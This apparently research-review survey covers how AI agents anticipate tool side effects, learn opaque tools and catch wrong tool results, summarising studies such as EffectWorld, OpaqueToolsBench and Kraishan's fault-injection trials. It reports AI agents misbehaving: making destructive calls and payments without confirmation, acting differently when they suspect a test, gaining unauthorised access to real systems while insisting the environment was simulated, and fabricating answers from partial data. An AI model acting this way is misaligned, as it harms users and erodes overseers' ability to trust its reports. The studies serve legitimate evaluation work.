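Each tool also comes with declarations of whether it is idempotent and which records it reads and writes. After a run, a program replays the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the starting state and checks them against these declarations. The agent must propose each destructive call and get the user's confirmation before making it, must not repeat a write that isn't idempotent, and must read whatever it is going to change before writing to it. To complete a task, the agent also has to reach the goal, report the required facts and leave everything else unchanged. A scripted user answers the agent's questions, always giving the same answer to the same question. The check doesn't need a human or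 language model to judge the run.

Kovalenko and Redchych used EffectWorld to train small open models, mainly the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, on 18 office tools for contacts, calendars, email and tasks. They gave the model general rules in words, including "confirm before any irreversible action", but didn't tell it which tools were irreversible, so it had to work that out from each tool's name, description and inputs. They then tested it on 498 new office tasks and on 547 tasks in an online shop, whose 17 tools it had never seen.

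The untrained model completed 53% of the office tasks and made 94 destructive calls without asking for confirmation. It asked before two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. After training, it completed 99% of the tasks and made no destructive calls without asking.

In the shop, training raised the completion rate from 74% to 79%, or to 83% with a cleaned-up set of training examples. But unconfirmed destructive calls also rose, from 7 to 37 with the original examples and to 24 with the cleaned-up ones. On tasks that involved buying something, the trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 cases. Three other small models followed the same pattern, with unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop rising from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39.

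According to the paper, the models had learned to ask for confirmation when they saw the names of particular office tools, such as `send_email`, rather than before irreversible actions in general. If so, showing them the annotations should help. Kovalenko and Redchych wrote each tool's effect into its description and renamed the office tools in a third of the EffectWorld training examples. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, but the rate of violations per task did not fall significantly. The share of purchase tasks in which the model bought after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%.

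The small improvement doesn't rule out the explanation, since the models saw only two sets of alternative names, which may be too few to break the habit. But the untrained model, which had seen no annotations, was more careful in the shop than any of these trained versions. Training may have both reduced the model's existing caution about spending money and tied new caution to particular names. Hiding all the names during training, as the developers of the tool-calling model Hammer did, would help separate these explanations.

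EffectWorld also shows why skipping a precaution is poor evidence that an agent didn't expect a tool's effect. In another version of the training, the model learned to decline requests when none of the offered tools fitted. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop rose to 64, and success on refunding delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%, because the model now issued refunds without asking. None of the added examples concerned what a refund does, so the model probably still expected refunds to have the same effect but had become more willing to act once a tool seemed to fit.

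The untrained model also asked when it didn't need to. When the user had said there was no need to ask before cancelling an event, it completed only 32% of the tasks, compared with 96% or more for the trained versions. It seems to ask more out of habit than because it has judged that the particular call requires it.

When an agent skips a confirmation, the tester can ask it, in a copy of the conversation, whether anyone could undo the action. If the agent answers that nobody could, it foresaw the consequence but failed to act on it, and adding detail to the tool's description probably won't help. If it wrongly answers that the user could undo the action, revising the description is a sensible first step.

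### Training models to predict what will happen

Developers have also begun to train models specifically to predict what follows an action. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained two models on more than ten million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment, including MCP tools, terminals and Android phones. From the instructions $c$, the earlier replies $o$ and the actions $a$ up to the present one, the model writes the reply it expects the environment to give next:

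$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c, o_{\leq t}, a_{\leq t}).$$

To measure accuracy, the team collected real replies that five frontier models had received on nine benchmarks, and had a judge score the predicted replies against them on five dimensions. The trained models scored significantly higher than existing frontier models. The score measures how faithful the predicted text is, not the percentage of effects predicted correctly.

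Such a model predicts only the result of a call. For `send_invoice`, it could predict "sent, invoice 412" perfectly without predicting that a reminder will follow, because hidden effects are by definition missing from the result. A tester who uses predicted results as evidence of what an agent expects would miss these hidden effects, which matter most here.

Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, predict something closer to an effect. A coding agent may change one service, run that service's tests and see them all pass, while another service that depended on the old behaviour stops working. The paper calls the components that a change breaks its *blast set*. If $x_t(v)$ records whether component $v$ works just before a change $a$, and $x_{t+1}(v)$ whether it works just after, then the blast set of $a$ is

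$$B(a) = \{v \mid x_t(v) \neq x_{t+1}(v)\}.$$

The conventional method maps which components depend on which, and marks everything connected to the change as affected. It raises false alarms about components that tolerate the change and misses any dependency that isn't on the map. Su and colleagues instead tried several alternative changes, restoring the system to the same state before each one, and trained a language model on records of what broke. On invented software systems that the model had not seen, its F1 score was 0.571, compared with 0.431 for the map. The model is still far from reliable, since its score is about the same as in the invoice example above, where the agent missed half of the changes.

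The map still worked better than the trained model for the dependencies it contained, but the model helped with those missing from the map. These remained very hard to predict in real software libraries. When the model was also given each component's use of the changed code, its F1 score on them rose only from 0.142 to 0.198.

Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. Two systems can have the same map and still respond differently to the same change, so no method that uses only the map can be right about both. The same limit applies to an agent that reads a tool description. If two billing services both describe their tool as "Sends an invoice to a customer by email" and only one also schedules a reminder, no agent can predict both correctly from those words. The tester should therefore report recall separately for effects that the description states or implies and for effects that it omits.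 Low recall on the stated or implied effects is a fault in the agent, but for omitted effects the tester can reasonably expect the agent only to recognise that there may be some it can't foresee.

### When the agent thinks the effect isn't real

An agent can fully understand a tool and still expect a call to have no consequences because it believes it is in a test. In most tests this belief is correct, since a simulated `send_invoice` doesn't send an email. If the tester asks what the call will change, the agent might answer that nothing real will happen and score zero for recall. It might also skip the confirmation because no real customer is affected, or be unusually careful because it thinks someone is grading it.

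Suspicion of this kind is common in current models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes results from automated behavioural audits in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

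So in more than two-fifths of these audits, the model's suspicion appeared to affect something it did. But the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction, which is cheema's main complaint. In an earlier system card, for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. The two-fifths figure comes from general audits of conduct, and the share could be higher or lower in a test of a billing tool. But Singapore AISI and Korea AISI observed agents behaving as if they knew they were in a simulation, in tests with simulated users and tools much like the ones a tester would build here.

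What an agent writes about its situation is weak evidence of what it believes. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which a configuration mistake let Claude models gain unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic initially took such statements as the explanation for the models' behaviour, but later concluded that it had relied on them too heavily.

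Its investigators edited the evidence the model saw, much as a tester edits a tool description, and restarted the model from points in the transcript. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In this case, the model's stated belief apparently influenced its actions less than its reasoning suggested.

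Anthropic then tested newer models in a simulated version of the incident. The models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. The statement was true this time, so the company is cautious about applying the result to real systems. Measuring an agent's expectations with simulated tools raises the same problem, because the results apply to real use only to the extent that the agent would behave the same way if it thought the tool was live.

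A tester can partly check whether an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test by running each task in a more and a less convincing version. For example, one version could include a plausible customer history and the other a customer named "Test User 1". If the agent's predictions and precautions differ between the versions, the tester should report both sets of results and treat the convincing version as the better guide to real use. Similar results suggest that suspicion had little effect, although the agent may have recognized both versions as tests.

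The wording and order of the questions also matter. In a copy of the conversation, the tester can ask what the call would change if the billing service were live, and score the answer against the ledger. The tester should wait until after that to ask whether the agent thinks the service is live, because this question may itself make the agent suspect that it isn't.

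## Letting the agent learn a tool by using it

When a tool's description is missing or vague, an agent can try the tool and see what it returns. This may be the only way to learn an intrinsically opaque tool, such as a search engine. Experience can replace a description if the tool behaves regularly, the agent can see the effects that matter, and mistakes do little harm. `send_invoice` doesn't meet the last two conditions, because every trial sends a real invoice and an agent could bill fifty clients without learning about the reminder.

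### Functions, chess engines and search tools without descriptions

Hallinan and colleagues built OpaqueToolsBench to measure how well agents learn from use. Its three parts hide different things.

The function-calling part, BFCL-Opaque, uses simple functions, such as one that fetches the weather. Each task gives the agent two to four functions with names like `function_1`. In the hardest version, the agent sees only these names. In the easier versions, it also sees either the original description or the names of the inputs. The main measure is the share of tasks the agent completes.

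In the chess part, the agent picks one of several engines each turn and plays the move that engine suggests. One version has three engines, with Elo ratings (the standard measure of playing strength) of 1200, 1800 and 2400. Another has four engines, each of which plays at 2400 in its own phase of the game and makes random legal moves otherwise. The engines all look the same to the agent. The benchmark records the agent's Elo rating and how often it picks the best engine.

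The search part divides a fixed collection of documents by subject among nine search tools, and the agent isn't told which tool covers which subject. In a variant, the agent also has a tool that searches the whole collection. The questions are very hard. Performance is measured by the share the agent answers correctly and the number of calls it makes.

### Rewriting the description from the record

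The same team's method, ToolObserver, alternates between using the tools and rewriting their descriptions:

1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks with the current descriptions, which may be empty, and the system records its reasoning, calls and results.
2. An editor, which is also a language model, reads the record in batches of ten attempts, together with the correct answers or a score, and proposes new descriptions for each batch.
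3. The editor merges the proposals, keeping claims that recur across batches and dropping the rest.
4. The agent starts again with the new descriptions. For chess and search, the team allowed three rounds.

In the function-calling part, each task brings unfamiliar tools, so there is nothing to train on. The editor reviews the record of that one task without seeing the correct answer. The loop ends when the editor leaves the descriptions unchanged or after ten rounds. In the hardest version, GPT-5 needed 3.4 rounds on average.

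Hallinan and colleagues compared ToolObserver with two earlier methods. Play2Prompt tries each tool by itself on invented queries before the agent starts any real task, so it can miss behaviour that shows up only over a sequence of calls. EasyTool condenses the existing description into short guidelines without trying the tool, so it helps little when the description contains hardly any information.

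| Test | Model | No description | EasyTool | Play2Prompt | ToolObserver | Accurate description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, phase specialists (Elo) | GPT-5 | 728 | 761 | 966 | 1020 | 1411 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 772 | 739 | 754 | 949 | 1243 |
| Chess, engines of different strength (Elo) | GPT-5 | 1572 | 1584 | 1622 | 1756 | 2341 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 1674 | 1645 | 1481 | 1778 | 2346 |
| Search, nine tools (% correct) | GPT-5 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
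| | GPT-5-mini | 3.1 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| Search, nine tools and a full search (% correct) | GPT-5 | 21.8 | 17.1 | 15.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 9.7 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 12.6 |

ToolObserver helped most with function calls. When GPT-5 had only the anonymous names, it completed 80% of tasks with ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt. When the agents had descriptions but no input names, they completed no tasks at first because they kept calling functions without inputs. ToolObserver raised this to 86%, compared with 95% with accurate documentation.

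The paper reports that ToolObserver achieved an average gain of 18.6% over the baselines across the whole benchmark. That average includes a gain of 36 percentage points over Play2Prompt in the hardest function-calling test and a gain of 0.3 points over no description in one of the search tests. The other headline figure, 3.5 to 7.5 times lower token use (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes), applies only to the comparison with Play2Prompt on function calling. Play2Prompt used about 1.7 million tokens exploring hundreds of functions, most of them irrelevant to the task, while ToolObserver explored only the functions a task offered.

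Results could improve even when the learned descriptions were false. ToolObserver's final description of the opening specialist recommends it for simplified positions, "especially endgames", where that engine moves at random. Its descriptions of the three engines of different strength present three styles of play and never mention that one engine is simply stronger. With these descriptions, GPT-5 picked the strongest engine 29.1% of the time, less often than it would have by choosing at random, but its Elo rating still rose. A tester therefore shouldn't use a description learned this way as the list of what a tool does.

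Newer models are much better at this kind of discovery. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, inputs and output labels. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed all five tasks in each of twenty runs, but the average completion rate across fifteen models was 32%, down from 93% with ordinary names. Successful runs also took three to five times as many actions when the names were meaningless. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 25 actions to 81.

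Those extra actions did no damage because all 28 tools only look things up. The trials in OpaqueToolsBench were harmless too. But each extra call to `send_invoice` would send another invoice.

### How many harmless trials are enough

Suppose an agent has sent thirty invoices and none of them caused harm. If each call does harm with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ calls in a row are harmless is $(1-p)^n$. The highest harm rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

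$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For thirty harmless trials this gives 9.5%, so a harm rate of nearly one in ten is still possible. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 harmless trials, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995. For $n$ harmless trials, the limit is approximately $3/n$. If one of the trials does cause harm, getting the limit below 1% takes 473 trials instead of 299.

The limit shows how little a short clean record can rule out. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero. A tool that harms someone in one call out of a hundred would get through thirty trials without harm 74% of the time. An agent that used such a tool to send a thousand invoices a year would send about ten harmful ones.

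The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. If nobody checked two weeks later, thirty trials counted as harmless may have produced thirty unwanted reminders.

Trials can easily fail to be independent. Thirty invoices sent to one customer on one afternoon are closer to one trial than to thirty, because a fault that depends on the customer or the date would affect all of them or none. Trials can also differ from real use. A real client list may contain an old address that now belongs to somebody else, a problem missing from the tidy records of invented customers. If the agent practised in Stripe's test mode, which sends no emails, it could not have learned from those trials where the emails go.

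Updates break the assumption that a tool will keep behaving as it did before. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two versions of GitHub's MCP server. When a call gives only the name of a new code repository, version 1.4.0 makes the repository private, while version 1.3.0 makes it public. An agent could create 299 private repositories under the newer version and then publish its user's code after the operator went back to the older one.

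The count should start again after each update, but the agent may not know that a tool has been updated. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to 16 MCP servers for up to 77 days. Seven tools began to respond differently, although every server's recorded version number stayed the same. The agent can't look up these changes in the official registry either, because the registry keeps no versions of tool definitions (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026). Changes to tools are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that, by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its initial collection and withdrawn another 22.1%.

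*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026), a paper on language models as parts of larger systems, recommends re-estimating reliability after every change. It also warns that an average error hides rare, large errors. Counting trials has a similar weakness, because a misspelt name and a payment to the wrong person each count as one harm.

### Finding out without doing harm

An agent that is unsure about a tool usually has other options besides calling it and hoping.

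| Option | What speaks for it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run, in which the tool reports what it would do | Uses the real data and changes nothing if it works as intended | Effects the preview leaves out |
| Trial on a copy of the system | Shows actual effects, including ones nobody described | Effects that depend on real data or outside services |
| Read-only probe | Shows the real system's records and settings | Anything stored where the agent can't look |
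| Asking the user | The user may know the tool, and can accept or refuse the risk | Effects the user doesn't know about either |

For the reminder, a read-only probe is probably best. The agent can look up an invoice that the designer sent last month and see whether the billing service scheduled anything afterwards. That invoice serves as the trial, so the agent doesn't have to email anyone. The agent needs to be sure that the probe is read-only, though. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* found that version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database tool, changed data even in its read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call.

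A dry run suits an agent that knows the tool but wants to check one particular call, such as which customers a bulk invoice would reach. A copy is better for a tool the agent knows nothing about, because the agent can make mistakes there. Some services also let the agent stage a change and undo it later, which makes trying the real tool less risky. If the effect is irreversible and none of these options would reveal it, the agent should ask the user. Asking about everything would take up the attention the user hoped to save by using an agent.

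A check is worth running only if some possible result would change what the agent does next and the check is expected to save more than it costs. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether models apply this rule to human and AI partners who make mistakes. They wrote 324 scenarios with stated costs and probabilities, so they could calculate the best choice at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every step in 96.9% of them. The other six models often ran tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was to skip the test, Claude Sonnet 5 ran it 29 times. In one case the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. An agent with real tools has a harder job, because nobody tells it the costs and probabilities.

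### Whether agents trust a tool less after it fails

How much a failure should lower an agent's trust in a tool depends on what caused it. Laplace's rule gives a simple estimate of the chance that a tool will work next time, $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$ after $s$ successes and $f$ failures. After thirty successes with no failures, the estimate is 97%. If the next call fails because of a passing network fault, the estimate drops only to 94%. If it fails because the provider has replaced the tool, the thirty successes no longer count, and the estimate for the new tool is about 33%.

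Agents find these two cases hard to tell apart. When Toh and colleagues reassigned a quarter of the tool names between tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 still completed every run, but it made 2.3 calls per task to names that no longer did what it had learned. When they also made 15% of calls time out and limited the number of steps for some tasks, it made 5.3 such calls per task and completed no runs.

Agents don't always change their habits even when a tool plainly fails. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools. Only one group worked at a time, and tools in the other two returned a failure message. The group that worked changed without notice. After a change to a group that had never worked before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite called no tool from that group in 57% of turns. GPT-5.5 completed 87% of turns, but it did so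 by calling the failing groups as well, and only a quarter of its calls went to the working one.

Ye then told the agents to reuse whatever had worked last and to switch after a failure. On a scale where 1 means every call after every change went to the working group, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.38 to 0.74. The two weaker models hardly improved. The stronger models could evidently act on the evidence of failure but made little use of it unprompted.

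A silent failure gives the agent no reason to lower its trust. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task with a calendar, task or mail tool, changed one detail of the tool, and set a similar task. In one case they renamed the `attendees` field `guests`. The service still accepted requests that used the old name but ignored that field, so it stored an event with no participants.

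Some changes reversed the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. In one condition, the documentation didn't explain what the number meant, and agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks. Experience with the current version raised this to 100%, and experience with the other version lowered it to 23%. In a condition with complete documentation, success with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Experienced agents had mostly stopped checking the documentation before acting, and did so in at most 6% of runs.

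Announcing the update raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling agents to read back the stored record and correct any mismatch raised it to 91%, but these agents needed more than twice as many model calls as agents with valid experience. None of the six models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the rates may differ for the leading models.

Agents respond to explicit warnings about a tool. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested was less likely to repeat false content from search results when those results were labelled as low in reliability. A harness that records a tool's failures could supply such a label.

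### Learned rules that the agent can withdraw

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the record outside the model, as a list of rules that evidence can overturn. Each rule has the form $C \land A \Rightarrow Y$, meaning that under condition $C$, action $A$ has the observable consequence $Y$. For the billing service, one rule might be "if the customer pays later, sending an invoice schedules a reminder".

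EvoBelief proposes a rule when an outcome contradicts the agent's prediction, or when the agent's next decision depends on something it doesn't know. The rule doesn't influence predictions or plans until it has held in at least two tasks and for at least two objects (here, customers). At least one of these cases must be independent of any decision the rule affected, so that a rule can't become established only through its own use.

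The agent may run an experiment to test a rule if the result could change what it does, it cannot answer the question from what it already knows, and it can carry out the test. Before the experiment, it decides which results would support the rule and which would count against it.

When a counterexample contradicts a rule, EvoBelief first narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence is left, EvoBelief suspends the rule but keeps the record, so that new support can restore it. If repeated counterexamples leave the rule with no support, EvoBelief retires it permanently.

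Wang and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid, a small simulated world where the agent has to find the key that opens a door. After twenty of forty episodes, the working key changed without notice. In two difficult versions of the task, Claude Haiku 4.5 with EvoBelief succeeded in 62% and 78% of episodes before the switch and in 95% and 82% after it. The same model without learned rules never exceeded 2%. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, EvoBelief raised the model's success rate from 43% to 66%. When the model could also look up what had happened in earlier tasks, EvoBelief raised the rate by less, from 57% to 69%.

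Two confirmations are enough when an action always has the same effect, but far too few for rare harm, because two harmless trials rule out only harm rates above 78%. For effects that vary at random, Wang and colleagues propose statistical tests instead of a fixed number of confirmations. For costly or irreversible experiments, they propose explicit risk limits or human approval.

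## Testing whether the agent notices wrong results

An agent can learn from a tool's failures only if it notices them. Suppose the designer asks how much Orla Brandt still owes, and the agent calls another of the billing service's tools, `get_balance`. The tool returns 900 euros instead of 1,200, in the usual format and with no error flag. The agent could catch the mistake because it sent the invoice earlier in the conversation. To find out whether it would, a tester can use fault injection, which means making a tool misbehave on purpose at a known point and watching what the agent does.

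*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) began this line of work by giving five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, 300 arithmetic problems, each with a false calculator answer. The false answers had a changed digit, sign or magnitude. The models tended to copy them, sometimes with an invented justification, and could do far worse than with no calculator. Warning the models that the tool might be wrong helped a great deal, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step.

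When the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer, GPT-4 was right at least 91% of the time under every prompt. The larger models spotted most false answers, even to problems they couldn't solve themselves. The smaller models, when warned, also rejected many correct answers. But the models in this test were asked to judge one particular answer, and an agent in the middle of a job isn't told which result to check.

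### Setting up the test

A test of a working agent takes five steps:

1. Choose the fault, such as an explicit error, half of a list or a plausible wrong number. The agent needs some way to tell that the result is wrong, such as an earlier message or a second tool. Otherwise its failure to notice means little.
2. Choose the moment. The fault should affect a call that the agent is almost certain to make, and the tester should set aside runs in which it never fired.
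3. Change only the message that the agent receives. The billing database still holds 1,200 euros, so another lookup can reveal the truth, and any wrong entry at the end is the agent's doing.
4. Run the same tasks without faults, at least twice each. These controls show how often the agent reports problems that don't exist and how much its results vary anyway.
5. Score separately whether the agent treated the result as a problem, whether it changed its plan and whether it still completed the task. An agent can remark that 900 euros looks low and report it all the same. It can also repeat the lookup out of habit and get the right figure without having suspected anything.

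*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reduces the variation between runs by recording every tool reply in a fault-free run, then replaying them to the agent with one changed. Calls that aren't in the recording go to the live tool. The tester can then add a proposed fix and repeat exactly the same fault. For the weakest agent tested, a Llama model, automatic retries raised success after a timeout from 3 runs in 10 to all 10. When the fault was out-of-date data, success stayed at 3 or 4 runs in 10 whatever the fix, presumably because nothing in the reply indicated that a retry was needed.

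### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services such as a file system, a trading platform and travel booking. Three of the four faults produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed input. The fourth kept the result's format but altered its content, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Each fault occurred at most once per trial. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

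A language model then read one call, its result and the agent's next words, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its input did not show whether there had been a fault. It agreed with a human on 86% of the 92 trials that both had labelled.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3% to 94.1% |
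| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7% to 71.2% |
| Normal result, no fault | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8% to 36.5% |

The rates for the three explicit errors were within a point of each other, although a timeout calls for a retry and a missing tool calls for a new plan. Agents seem to react mainly to the error message. A wrong value comes without one, so the agent has to compare the result with something it already knows, such as the size of a fuel tank or how long the same list was a moment ago.

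The six models were three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. After a fault, the reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary ones, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both kinds recovered about equally often. The differences were clearest in the Qwen pair and too small to distinguish from chance in the DeepSeek pair.

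Kraishan's measure counts only what the agent wrote, so a model that spotted the fault while thinking and changed its plan without saying so would count as not noticing. This would produce the same pattern of fewer remarks and more changes of plan, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes a model less observant.

Telling agents to check their results did not clearly help them notice errors in Kraishan's experiment. Kraishan added a line to the prompt of both Claude models asking them to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. Noticing rose by 0.6 points in the ordinary model and 2.5 in the reasoning one, but both increases could be due to chance. For plausible wrong values, noticing fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. The warning in Sun and colleagues' experiment may have worked better because their models had only one output to judge and weren't carrying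 out a plan at the same time.

Recovery was harder to measure. Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the simulated services ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. But two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, so recovery rates should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. The rate after a plausible wrong value was 60.4%, partly because the measure misses wrong answers that leave the services unchanged. If an agent wrongly tells the designer that Orla Brandt owes 900 euros, nothing changes in the billing system, so the trial would count as recovered. For lookup tasks, the tester should also compare the agent's final answer with the correct one.

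### How many alarms are justified

Whether a user should believe an agent's alarm depends on how often the tool is wrong in the first place. Suppose 5% of its results are silently wrong and the agent behaves as in Kraishan's trials. Out of 1,000 results, 50 are wrong, and the agent flags about 29 of them. The other 950 are correct, and it flags about 255 of those. The share of alarms that are justified is

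$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.588}{0.05 \times 0.588 + 0.95 \times 0.268} \approx 0.10.$$

Only about one alarm in ten points to a wrong result. A result the agent accepts is only slightly more likely to be right than any other result from the tool, since 21 of the 716 accepted results are wrong, or 2.9% compared with 5% overall. About 31% of the tool's results would have to be wrong for half of the alarms to be correct.

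Kraishan's intervals are wide, and using their extremes gives answers from 6% to 17%. The 26.8% may also overstate the false-alarm rate, because the simulated services produce genuine errors, such as failed logins, even in fault-free trials. Kraishan excluded trials in which the judged call itself returned a genuine error, which agents rightly flagged 90% of the time. But in the remaining trials, an agent might still have been commenting on a genuine error from an earlier step. Even if the true false-alarm rate were only 10%, about three in four alarms would be unjustified.

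False alarms matter less if all they trigger is a second lookup. If each one interrupts the designer, she will probably stop reading them.

### Why partial data misleads more than a refusal

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) judge agents by their final answers in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, uses real files and databases and a local web server. Each of its 30 tasks has a known correct answer and another way to reach it if a tool fails. They ran four agents 2,100 times with a fault. They counted an answer as fabricated if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

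| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but it fabricated more than three times as often. Reporting only the share of correct answers would hide this difference.

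The type of fault mattered even more than the model. When a tool returned partial data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer, compared with 15.3% when the operating system denied access to a file. Of the runs with denied access, 78.1% ended in an honest failure. The figure for partial data is probably an underestimate, because in 84 of the 307 runs where that fault was triggered, the result contained nothing the fault could damage.

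In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up correctly and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the real total was 48,750. If the tool had refused the request, the agent would have had to invent a number or admit that it had none. Half a table still gives a plausible total, so the agent can report a wrong answer without inventing anything.

Kaynar and colleagues tested this explanation by damaging the same call in three ways. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, an empty but valid result in 19.8%, and an explicit denial in 16.0%. So the content of the reply made a large difference even when the rest of the fault stayed the same. The difference was small for the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which fabricated in 33% of runs even after a denial.

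Agents rarely rechecked partial or malformed data. In 91% of the runs with these faults, they repeated the affected call at most once. Repeating it would have returned damaged data again, so they needed to suspect the result and try another approach.

When the agents had to act without writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. This is consistent with Kraishan's comparison, because the ordinary models in it could also write out their steps. An instruction never to state a value that no tool had returned lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall. It did not lower it with partial data, where the rate was 40%, because an agent that believes it has the whole table doesn't think the instruction applies.

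### Whether the agent had anything to notice

An agent that relies on a false result may have ignored contrary evidence or may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by recording when contrary evidence first appeared in the conversation and when the agent first used the affected fact. It tests five fairly recent models: GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and two from DeepSeek.

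One fault made an airline tool report that a flight change had succeeded when the reservation was unchanged. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of these, the agent overlooked evidence it already had, since it had looked up the reservation and received the true details. In the other 84, the agent didn't check in time; it looked only after relying on the report in 27 and never looked in 57. Those 84 runs call for a read-back (a second call to see whether the change was made) rather than closer attention to results.

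Whether agents read the reservation back depended on the model and on small cues. GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the reservation before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs, while one of the DeepSeek models never did in 30 runs. When the team removed a cue to read the reservation back, agents did so in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76.

In another test, the tool returned a round trip whose return date was earlier than its outbound date. All five models treated the impossible date as fact across all 149 runs. Newer models evidently don't catch every inconsistency, even one between two dates in the same reply.

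He and colleagues also distinguish preventing an error from withdrawing it later and from repairing its effects. In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent looked up the reservation too late, it no longer stood by the false report at the end. But it had already acted on the report, and correcting it in the conversation doesn't undo that action.

Checking a result helps only if the check returns correct information. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave data-analysis agents corrupted results but left the source tables intact. One corrupted result, for example, paired the highest revenue with the wrong store. On 118 tasks, the success rate of GPT-based agents fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software framework around the model.

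In the main experiments the tool corrupted only one result. Having Claude Haiku 4.5 redo the whole task without seeing its first answer raised its success rate from 89% to 100%. Showing it the first answer and telling it to check that answer against the source data gave 90%, although human raters found that the automatic scorer had marked some correct answers wrong under this method. So a second pass can help even if the agent doesn't suspect an error. In a separate experiment on public data, second attempts were right 48 times out of 48 when the tool returned correct data and 0 times out of 48 when it returned corrupted data again. The tester should therefore report whether the fault was temporary or persistent.

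### What the studies count as noticing

The studies measure different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Study | What it measures | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Whether the model rejects a false output when asked to judge it | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+, Gemini 1.5 |
| Kraishan | Whether the agent's next words treat the result as a problem | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, Qwen3 |
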